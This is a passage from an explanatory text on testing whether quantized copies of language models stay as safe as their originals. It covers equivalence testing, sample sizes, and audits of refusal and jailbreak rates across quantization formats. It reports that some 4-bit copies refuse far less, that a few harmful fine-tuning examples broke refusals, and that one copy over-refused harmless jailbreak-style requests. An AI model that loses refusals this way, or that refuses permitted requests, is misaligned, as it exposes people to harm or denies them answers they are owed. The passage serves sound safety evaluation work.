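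Real systems can be this unstable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web software, reports two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 changed between pass and fail, coincidentally the same 11.5% as in the running example. Programming tasks involve many steps, so a tiny early difference can grow, and a short refusal test may well be steadier. But Larsen also found that many refusal labels changed between runs of the same model.

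The remedy is to run the original twice and use the churn between the two runs as a baseline. If the runs differ on 10% of the requests, a churn of 11.5% between the original and the copy is unsurprising. If they differ on only 1%, compression probably caused most of the 11.5%. Some multiple-choice tests don't need a baseline, because the software reads the model's probability for each option instead of sampling a reply. When Rababah and colleagues repeated tests of this type, they got identical results every time.

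The scoring method can change the results too. Singh took one set of answers from a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text. The model's score on the mathematics problems rose from 0.232 to 0.566. The stricter rule rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. Like the judge, the extraction rule has to be the same for both models.

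Rababah and colleagues may have tested the original models differently from the quantized copies, which would affect their comparisons between the two. Llama 3.2 3B scored 74% on the science questions and its 8-bit copy scored 63%, but the 4-bit copy scored only slightly lower than the 8-bit one. Rounding to 8 bits should do much less damage than rounding to 4, so the drop from 74% to 63% probably came from some difference in how they ran or scored the tests. Their proof about equal scores does not depend on these results.

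Even when compression causes the changes, more change need not mean lower quality. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each copy's next-token probabilities were from the original's. This is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability in the original and q is its probability in the copy. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

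Across all the copies, those further from the original scored lower on tasks such as coding and mathematics, with correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. Within this group, copies further from the original still tended to have more churn, but the changes were not reliably for the worse.

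These near-zero correlations are less striking than they look, because Nikolić and colleagues set the group's boundary at a point below which they could detect no correlation, and each group contained only 16 or 17 copies. Still, the result fits the formula, in which a copy's distance from the original mostly reflects V, the number of changes, while its score also depends on f, the share of those changes that are improvements.

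For refusals, even f doesn't measure how harmful the new answers are, because it counts every new answer to a harmful request equally. One of the 60 newly answered requests might produce working instructions for a poison, and another a vague paragraph that anyone could find in an encyclopedia. The evaluator has to read the replies to tell them apart.

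## Testing for equivalence within a stated margin

A safety test can find no significant difference between two models because it uses too few requests. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to an original and its 4-bit copy. The copy answers nine that the original refused and refuses three that the original answered, so its refusal rate is 6 percentage points lower. If the copy were no worse overall, a split at least this bad would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability, the *p-value*, is below 5%, so the developer could truthfully report no significant loss of refusals.

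With a smaller test, an evaluator is more likely to miss a real difference and report that none was found. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets a margin in advance and can claim equivalence only if the data show that the difference is smaller than the margin.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence after a test for a difference came out non-significant. Only 23% of the studies used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

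### McNemar's test looks for a difference

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the standard way to look for a difference between two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items. It uses only the items on which the results differ. Let b be the number of requests that the original refused and the copy answered, and c the number that changed the other way. If the models have the same underlying refusal rate, each changed request is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so b and c should be close. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the running example, b is 60 and c is 55, so the statistic is 25/115, or about 0.22.

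In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of this test, which checks only whether the copy is worse, to compressed language models. Its p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses, which is about 0.35 for 60 heads in 115 tosses. The test would have flagged the copy only if at least 67 of the 115 changes had been lost refusals, which would have lowered its refusal rate by at least 1.9 points.

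With enough questions, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues asked each model more than 20,000 benchmark questions. The test flagged a version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored only 0.29 points below the original. That version kept the original weights but did part of its calculation in 8 bits.

They also measured churn without compression. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B, with the same settings or with different software or hardware, changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scored results. An 8-bit copy of that model had 8.7% churn and no loss in accuracy, while a different 8-bit setup had 9.0% churn and a significant loss of 0.79 points. They therefore judge whether a model has got worse by the direction of the flips rather than the number.

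Passing this test is weak evidence of safety, and Kübler and colleagues note that a copy that barely passes may have lost some accuracy. Failing it can also matter little to users, since few would notice a loss of 0.29 points.

### Two one-sided tests look for equivalence

Drug regulators had to solve this problem for generic drugs, which must deliver about as much active ingredient to the bloodstream as the brand-name product. Companies used to support that claim by testing for a difference and not finding one. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed what was wrong with this method in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). In the paper's example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and a study observes a difference of 10. If the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate,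 is 6 units, the drugs are declared equivalent. A company that ran a more precise study, with a standard error of 2 units, would fail because its study would show that the difference is real.

Schuirmann recommended *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. For a margin m, the evaluator tests separately whether the data rule out a true difference of −m or lower and whether they rule out one of +m or higher. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both. In Schuirmann's example, TOST reverses both verdicts, because the true difference could plausibly exceed 20 units when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2.

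In the running example, both models received the same 1,000 requests. The standard error of the net difference is therefore

√((churn − net difference²)/n) = √((0.115 − 0.005²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0107,

or 1.07 percentage points. Treating the two refusal rates as if they came from separate sets of requests would give 1.36 points, which overstates the uncertainty.

Each one-sided test succeeds at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit. With a margin of 3 points, the observed difference of −0.5 is 2.5 points above the lower limit (2.33 standard errors) and 3.5 points below the upper one (3.26 standard errors), so the copy passes. The copy fails with a margin of 2 points, because the difference is then only 1.5 points above the lower limit (1.40 standard errors).

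A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −0.5, from about −2.3 to +1.3 points. The copy is equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, so it is equivalent at a margin of 3 points but not 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

Lakens explains that the results of a difference test and an equivalence test can combine in four ways. The table applies a 2-point margin to three of Kübler and colleagues' accuracy comparisons and to the refusal rates in the running example.

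| Variant | Net difference in points (90% interval) | Shown to be worse? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit copy | +0.04 (−0.3 to +0.4) | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, partly 8-bit | −0.29 (−0.5 to −0.1) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit copy | −1.73 (−2.1 to −1.4) | Yes | No |
| Running example | −0.5 (−2.3 to +1.3) | No | No |

The partly 8-bit Llama is measurably worse than the original but close enough to count as equivalent. The running example is inconclusive, and only testing more requests could settle it.

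Sending 1,000 requests to the copy measures its refusal rate directly, without a comparison to the original. The comparison is useful for judging whether results that are hard to repeat, such as those from several weeks of expert attempts to jailbreak the original, also hold for the copy. However, equivalence on a quick refusal test supports only premise 2 of the argument by analogy, because models with similar refusal rates may not resist experts similarly well.

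### How many items the test needs

Even if the two models in the running example had identical true refusal rates, a test with 1,000 requests and 11.5% churn would show equivalence within a 2-point margin only about 17% of the time. This probability is the test's *power*, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The number of items needed follows from the standard error. If the true difference is zero, the standard error is √(churn/n). The observed difference has to stay z_a = 1.645 standard errors inside each limit, and it will also vary by chance, so the evaluator needs some extra room, z_b standard errors, to allow for that. The margin must cover both:

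margin = (z_a + z_b) × √(churn/n)

Solving for n gives

n = ((z_a + z_b) × √churn / margin)²

Singh uses this formula with z_b = 0.84, because a normally distributed error stays below 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. That would give 80% power if the copy had to pass only one test. In TOST it must pass two, and it fails the upper-limit test if the error is above +0.84 standard errors and the lower-limit test if the error is below −0.84. Each happens 20% of the time, so the copy passes only 60% of the time.

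For 80% power, each test can fail only 10% of the time, which requires z_b = 1.28. Lakens uses this value when the true difference is zero, as does Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. With 11.5% churn and a 2-point margin, the two values give:

- z_b = 0.84: n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.339 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,780
- z_b = 1.28: n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.339 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,460

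The correction raises all of Singh's required sample sizes by about 39%. For MMLU with typical churn and a 2-point margin, the required number of questions rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. Singh's verdicts on published claims do not change, because the tests that were large enough were well above the minimum.

These figures assume that the models really are equal. If the copy's true refusal rate is half a point lower, only 1.5 points of the margin remain, and the evaluator needs about 3,160 requests. In this case 0.84 is about right, because nearly all the failures occur at the lower limit. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of requests needed. Lower churn reduces the number. At 4.8%, the median Singh found for newer compressed copies, about 1,030 requests are enough for a 2-point margin.

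Kübler and colleagues propose saving work by removing test items whose scores rarely change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Dropping these would have nearly halved the test and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions on which a 4-bit copy's score differed from the original's. This is sensible when measuring accuracy but risky when measuring refusals, because the requests that a model refuses every time probably include the most dangerous ones, and losing one of those refusals could matter more than losing 20 borderline ones. The evaluator would also have to keep dividing by the full number of items, including the removed ones, or the same changes would produce a larger difference.

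### When one direction is enough

A *non-inferiority* test checks only whether the variant is worse than the original by more than the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power. Since only one test has to succeed, z_b = 0.84 is correct here, and Singh's formula gives the right sample size, about 1,780 requests in the running example. The lower end of the copy's interval in that example is −2.3, so the copy is non-inferior at a margin of 3 points but not at 2.

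A one-sided test is usually enough for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator only has to rule out a material increase. A one-sided test also seems enough for refusals of harmful requests, but there the evaluator has to rule out a material decrease, since extra refusals do not help anyone do harm.

A copy that refused every request would pass this test, but it would be useless and sometimes dangerous, because a person who asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix needs an answer. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. To limit it, the evaluator can send both models a separate set of harmless requests and test whether the copy's refusal rate exceeds the original's by more than some margin. A large rise in refusals of harmful requests is also worth checking, because a judge may label garbled text as a refusal.

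Lakens points out that the two limits need not be the same distance from zero. An evaluator might accept a drop of up to 2 percentage points in the refusal rate on harmful requests but a rise of up to 5. With 11.5% churn, about 1,780 requests would then be enough for both tests, because a copy with the same true refusal rate would almost never fail the test at the upper limit.

Some uses need equally strict limits on both sides. If researchers study a 4-bit copy because the original is too expensive to run, then publish the results as findings about the original, they will mislead readers whichever way the copy differs from it.

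### Choosing the margin

A statistical test can show whether a difference lies within 2 points, but not whether a 2-point difference is acceptable. Schuirmann wrote that this choice should be made by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician". According to the FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the agency has recommended TOST since 1992. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products' average blood measurements usually has to lie between 80% and 125%. Those limits reflect a clinical judgment that a product outside them should not be marketed. The FDA's final guidance (2026) includes separate methods for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that a small change in dose can cause serious harm.

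A margin can also be based on the smallest difference people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients who rate their lower back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. Patients start to say they feel slightly better when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so smaller differences count as unimportant.

Margins in language-model research vary widely. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 10 points to compare models' scores on logic puzzles in English and Korean. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), people rated how closely models' answers matched an expert's. Among eight models with similar ratings, all 28 pairs were equivalent at 5 points and 24 at 3 points. None of these margins was meant for refusals. A 10-point margin would allow a model's refusal rate to fall from 90% to just above 80%,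 which nearly doubles the number of harmful requests it answers.

The same margin also allows a larger proportional increase in answered harmful requests when the original model refuses more of them. If the original refuses 90% of harmful requests, a fall of 2 percentage points raises the number answered per 1,000 from 100 to 120. If it refuses 99%, the number triples, from 10 to 30.

A better way to set the margin is to start from the harm. Suppose a company's model receives 50,000 requests a year for help with petty fraud, and the company decides it could tolerate at most 500 additional answers. The margin is then 500/50,000, or 1 percentage point. With 11.5% churn, TOST would need about 9,850 test requests and a non-inferiority test about 7,110, assuming the test requests resemble the ones people really send. For nerve agents, the company might not tolerate a single additional working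 answer, and no test of this kind could establish a margin that small.

Two shortcuts avoid this judgment, but both can make it easier to pass with poor evidence. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. In safety testing, this would give smaller tests wider margins. At 11.5% churn, the margin would be about 3.1 points for a test with 1,000 requests and about 9.9 points for one with 100.

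The other shortcut sets the margin by the original's variation from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) cites a definition by Helcig and colleagues under which quantization is "statistically lossless" if the copy stays within that variation. This is reasonable when the aim is to show that compression made no practical difference. But an original that refuses erratically gets a wider margin than one that refuses consistently, even though extra harmful answers from its copy would do just as much damage.

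### Many kinds of harm need many tests

An equivalence result for the overall refusal rate can hide a severe drop in one category. In the earlier example where all the newly answered requests were about chemical weapons, the copy still passes at 3 points overall, even though its refusal rate on the 200 chemical weapons requests fell by 30 points.

The remedy is to test each category separately, but the number of requests needed grows quickly. With 200 requests and 11.5% churn, the 90% interval extends almost 4 points on either side of the observed difference, so even a copy with exactly the same score would fail at a 2-point margin. Testing ten categories with 2,460 requests each takes 24,600 requests. If an equally safe copy has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that 11% to 80% takes about 4,450 requests per category.

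If the copy must pass the test in every category, the evaluator does not need to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. A copy that exceeds the margin in any category has at most about a 5% chance of passing that category's test, so its chance of passing all of them is no higher.

Tests for a difference have the opposite problem, because one significant result is enough to reject a copy. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, an undamaged copy has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results. A pooled test combines all the items into one set and works best when the damage is spread evenly. A "max drop" test takes the category with the clearest decline and simulates how often chance alone would produce a decline that clear in any category. Fisher's method combines the p-values from the separate tests, and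 its strengths lie between those of the other two.

In the chemical weapons example, the pooled test would miss the problem because it compares 60 changes in one direction with 55 in the other. The max drop test would detect it because all 60 changes in that category were lost refusals, and a fair coin would land heads 60 times in a row about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

### Rare disasters

Some failures are too rare to show up in an average, even within one category. Suppose a copy gives a working recipe for a nerve agent once in every 10,000 requests for one. In a test with 1,000 such requests, there is about a 90% chance that the copy never gives a working recipe.

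A test with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. This bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests.

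To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. Even a copy with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half that limit, would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A failure-free record for the original reduces these numbers only if the evaluator has independent grounds for thinking that compression leaves such failures equally rare.

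The trials also have to be independent. Larsen's 17,520 responses from each model, for example, covered only 876 requests. Repeating a request shows how reliably the model refuses it, but reveals little about how the model handles other requests. The bound also applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the test, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model answers.

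## Whether a quantized model stays as safe as the original

Most 8-bit copies that researchers have tested refuse harmful requests about as often as their originals, but 4-bit copies are unpredictable. Some refuse far less, some refuse more, and many hardly change. Researchers have tried quick checks, such as general quality scores, to find the copies that refuse less, but these have missed some of the worst cases.

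### How the methods differ

Simple rounding works on small groups of weights, often 64 each. If the weights in one group lie between −0.30 and 0.45, the 16 values of a 4-bit number are 0.05 apart, as in the earlier example where 0.137 became 0.15. An 8-bit number has 256 values, about 0.003 apart over the same range, so 0.137 becomes 0.138. Rounding errors are typically about 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4.

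GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text to reduce the damage. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far. AWQ finds the weights that handle the largest inputs when the model reads the calibration text. It scales these up before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards, which shrinks their relative errors. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods aim to preserve a model's usefulness and often neglect its safety.

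GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Versions of a model in this format have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. Q4_K_M stores some parts of the model more precisely than others, so it averages closer to 5 bits than 4. People can make these files with or without calibration text.

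### Why refusals might be fragile

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. A small change in those tokens can turn a refusal into an answer.

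Suppose that, for a borderline request, the original model assigns a 52% probability to opening with a refusal and 48% to opening with a helpful answer. At temperature zero, it always refuses. If rounding shifts three percentage points from the refusal to the helpful answer, the quantized copy always answers. The same shift would make no difference if the original assigned the refusal a 99% probability.

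Some evidence supports this account. Kaya, Razan and Shivam found that compression broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized copies on tests of social bias. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was very uncertain as when it was confident.

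But the account doesn't predict whether a copy will refuse more or less overall, because the copy can just as easily refuse a borderline request that the original answers as answer one that the original refuses.

### Good quality scores and lost refusals

Many developers check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether this is safe. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six are baselines and 45 are compressed copies.

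Kadadekar scored quality by comparing each model's text with reference answers and by rating its coherence. The safety tests covered refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar then paired each quality measure with each safety measure and calculated, for each model, whether copies with higher quality were also safer. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other.

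This result is weaker than it sounds, because the models would usually split even if quality and safety were unrelated. Each model's correlation would then be positive or negative by chance, and all six would have the same sign only about 3% of the time. Splits in all 36 pairings give no support for using quality as a stand-in for safety, but they don't show that better quality goes with worse safety in any particular model. Kadadekar also treats them as a rough screen, because each correlation is based on only a handful of copies.

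The stronger evidence comes from nine copies whose main quality score fell by less than 2 points or rose, while their refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points. A developer who checked only the quality score could have approved all nine. Seven of them were made with AWQ or GPTQ, although those methods produced only 11 of the 45 copies.

The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had the largest loss. Its refusal rate fell by 68.2 points, while its score for similarity to the reference answers rose by 8.5 points. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which describes the same experiments, attributes the rise to degenerate output, including more repetition, so the higher score didn't mean the copy had improved. Reading a few of its replies might have revealed this. Some of the lost refusals may also have been replaced by useless text rather than harmful help.

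The measured loss here also depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a rule that looks for set phrases and a judge model. The 68-point figure seems to come from the rule, because no GPTQ copy lost more than 51.4 points by the judge's count, which is still a very large loss. The table gives the judge's results by format.

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in points | Copies that kept their quality but lost at least 10 points of refusals |
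|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

(The last column uses the direct refusal count, which is why the Q3_K_S copy appears there despite the smaller change in the middle column.)

The higher-bit GGUF copies changed very little. Even Q4_K_M, which stores only slightly more bits per weight than AWQ and GPTQ, never changed the refusal rate measured by the judge by more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest-bit format that needs only a light review.

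A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of the responses and agreed with the first judge on 89.9%. None of the nine copies changed category. But no person checked the labels, and the two judges could both mislabel the same kinds of replies, such as those that open with a warning and then help anyway.

Copies whose refusal openings became more varied, with fewer stock phrases, also tended to refuse less often (a correlation of −0.78). Kadadekar combined four measures of this drift into an index, which flagged all nine copies that lost refusals and a tenth borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45. The index looks promising, but Kadadekar built it from those same copies, so it needs testing on new ones.

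### Kaya's 8-bit control

Kadadekar's study shows that refusals can fall sharply after compression, but not whether the rounding error itself matters or any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry.

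In the *forced start* setting, each model received a harmful request and the opening words of a helpful reply, and had to continue it. This tests how easily a refusal breaks once a reply has begun to comply. In the *free start* setting, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself, as it would in most real misuse. The forced start used 562 requests and the free start used 400.

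Kaya also made an 8-bit copy of each model as a control. These copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but in the forced start only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's word for word. The judge's label changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of the requests. The rates of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and each change was small enough to be due to chance.

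Rerunning the original produced identical text every time, so random sampling didn't cause those changed labels. Even a tiny disturbance to the weights can therefore cause churn of around 10% with no net loss of safety. At 4 bits the churn was about twice as high, between 8.0% and 18.5%. Kaya judged each 4-bit copy by its net shift, using McNemar's test to compare that shift with chance. The 8-bit copy served as an example of a harmless change.

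### One copy became less safe, another refused more

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B became less safe in the forced start. According to the judge, it continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also hand-labelled 400 pairs of replies from this setting, across the three models, without knowing which version had written each reply. Based on these labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

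The two estimates differ mainly because Kaya cut off the replies at a fixed length, and many began to comply just before the cutoff. Kaya counted those replies as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if they contained the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels show that this copy got worse, but the size of the change is uncertain. In the free start, the same copy showed no significant change.

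The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite. With a forced start, its rate of harmful replies didn't change. With a free start, it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, a drop of 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0; figures are rounded). This result relies on the judge model, without human labels, but a second automated judge also found a drop, of 7.2 points.

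The quantized copy had fewer successful jailbreaks than the original, but it seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not they are harmful. When Kaya sent harmless requests in that style, the copy refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original. Both refused plainly worded harmless requests at about the same rate. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so the evidence is weaker.

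Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either setting. In the free start, its 4-bit copy complied with jailbreaks 3.8 percentage points more often than the original (interval 0.2 to 7.5). That difference was not significant after Kaya corrected for multiple tests, but the result doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent within Kaya's 5-point margin either. In an earlier batch of 200 prompts, the difference had been 10 points. Much of that gap disappeared on new prompts, which is a good reason to distrust an audit that reports results only from the prompts that revealed the problem.

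### Shuffled, reversed and scaled errors

To find out where the two shifts came from, Kaya altered the rounding error of every weight. When 0.137 rounds to 0.15, for example, the error is +0.013. A mirrored copy reverses the error, so this weight becomes 0.124. Shuffled copies move the +0.013 to another weight in the same group, and noise copies replace the errors with random numbers of the same overall size. All three kinds of copy disturb the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does. Kaya also made copies with half and twice the real error (0.1435 and 0.163 in this example).

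The table shows how far each copy's rate of harmful or compliant replies moved from the original's, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
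| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The effects of shuffled and random errors of the same size averaged close to zero, so the models were not simply reacting one way to any disturbance of that size. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and increasing the error increased the shift almost linearly. The direction of the shift therefore depends on which weights go up and which go down.

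Neither mirrored copy on its own differed significantly from the original, although each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The explanation is also less complete for Llama. Its three shuffled copies all complied less often, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the shift in the real 4-bit copy. Shuffling keeps the same set of errors within each group, so the sizes of those errors may account for part of the effect. Six altered copies per model are too few to settle this.

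The range for Llama matters as much as the average. One random error made it comply 6.5 points more often, and one shuffled error made it comply 7.3 points less often. The effects of quantizing roughly cancel on average, but a particular copy could comply more or less often than the original. An audit of one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence about a copy made by another method.

Kaya's tests of other methods support this. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B had nearly the same forced-start problem as the simply rounded copy (+4.8 points), but an AWQ copy of Llama did not become less compliant. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's overall result, even though it changed 15.8% of the labels for one and 11.5% for the other. Kaya left out one GPTQ conversion that failed completely.

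None of the quick checks predicted which copies would behave differently. The format that most damaged Qwen2.5 3B's ability to predict text left its forced-start behaviour unchanged. The Llama copy with half the real error predicted text almost as well as the original, but its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower. Kaya also measured activity along an internal direction associated with refusal, and this activity changed in several copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

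### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B, with very different results. In Kadadekar's tests, the copies' refusal rates fell by 22.7 and 20.9 points. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. They used different conversion software, requests and judges, so both could be right about the copies they made.

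The safety ranking of quantization methods can reverse from one model to another. According to Kaya, Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 quantized models and found that no method was consistently the safest. Their 4-bit QUIK copy of Llama 3.1 8B was about as safe as the original. On Mistral 7B, however, QUIK was the worst of the three 4-bit methods they tried, cutting the share of replies that a judge model rated as safe from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ did best, with 83.1%.

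Prasad and Pal (2026) found more reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, and a panel of six judge models labelled the roughly 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit AWQ copy than against the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, which had the weakest defences to begin with. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5% of the time before quantization and 36.0% after.

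That exception fits the idea that rounding breaks weak refusal behavior, though one model can't establish it. A developer with a strongly aligned model may reasonably expect fewer problems at 4 bits, but Kaya's results suggest that relying on this without a test is risky.

Chen and colleagues found that every quantization method they tried made both of their models less safe. They used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are older than most of the models in the other audits, and attacked them partly by changing the sampling settings. Across six such settings, attacks on a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 succeeded 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points more often than attacks on the original under the same setting. For Gemma, the increase was 5.7 to 7.5 points. Some of their other figures look worse, but those compare AWQ copies under the altered settings with originals under the default ones, so they don't isolate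 the effect of quantization.

The **build** of a copy includes any data used to make it. Three of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested fine-tune the model as part of compression. When the training examples were harmless, attacks on the 4-bit copies of Llama 2 succeeded between 16.9% and 42.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the original. With only ten harmful examples, the rates rose to between 71.2% and 85.3%. Most of that increase must come from the examples, since the number of bits was the same. Readers can't tell from a label such as "4-bit" whether a copy has had extra training.

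Different judges can score the same replies differently. In Kadadekar's study, the phrase-matching rule and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart for the same copy of Mistral 7B. The human raters in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues had a separate label for gibberish. In a 2-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, but the share of unsafe replies rose by only 6.1. Gibberish made up nearly all the rest. A test with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have counted the gibberish as one or the other.

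**Prompts and settings** also explain some of the disagreement. Each of Kaya's two 4-bit shifts appeared in only one of the two settings, so an audit that used only jailbreaks would have missed the problem with Qwen2.5 3B. Prasad and Pal found that temperature was often a larger risk than precision. At a temperature of 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% for vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Compression and high temperature did not generally make each other's effects worse.

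The same drop in refusals can also look large or small depending on whether an audit reports it as a relative change or in percentage points. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the medical model Meditron 7B refused 10.2% of harmful medical requests before quantization and 7.3% at 4 bits, a relative drop of more than a quarter but a difference of less than 3 percentage points. Refusal rates among the study's five original models ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than any caused by quantization. A clinic would therefore gain more from choosing the right original model than from avoiding 4-bit copies.

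### Changes that affect some groups more than others

An overall bias score can stay the same while particular groups fare much worse. Hua and colleagues put 13 sets of questions to their ten originals and 50 copies. On one set, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. They warn that their automated judge was imprecise on some of the sets with free-form answers.

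After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes in overall bias were statistically significant, and these were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. But bias grew by up to 18.6% for some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others. The pattern varied between model families, so a developer couldn't predict from one model which groups would face more bias in the next.

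### How far the number of bits helps

An 8-bit copy is the safer choice if there is enough memory for it. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction, and Kadadekar's Q8_0 copies moved by at most 2.6 points. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit copies showed four to six times as many changes as the 8-bit ones. This is fairly good evidence that a refusal result carries over to an 8-bit copy to within a few points.

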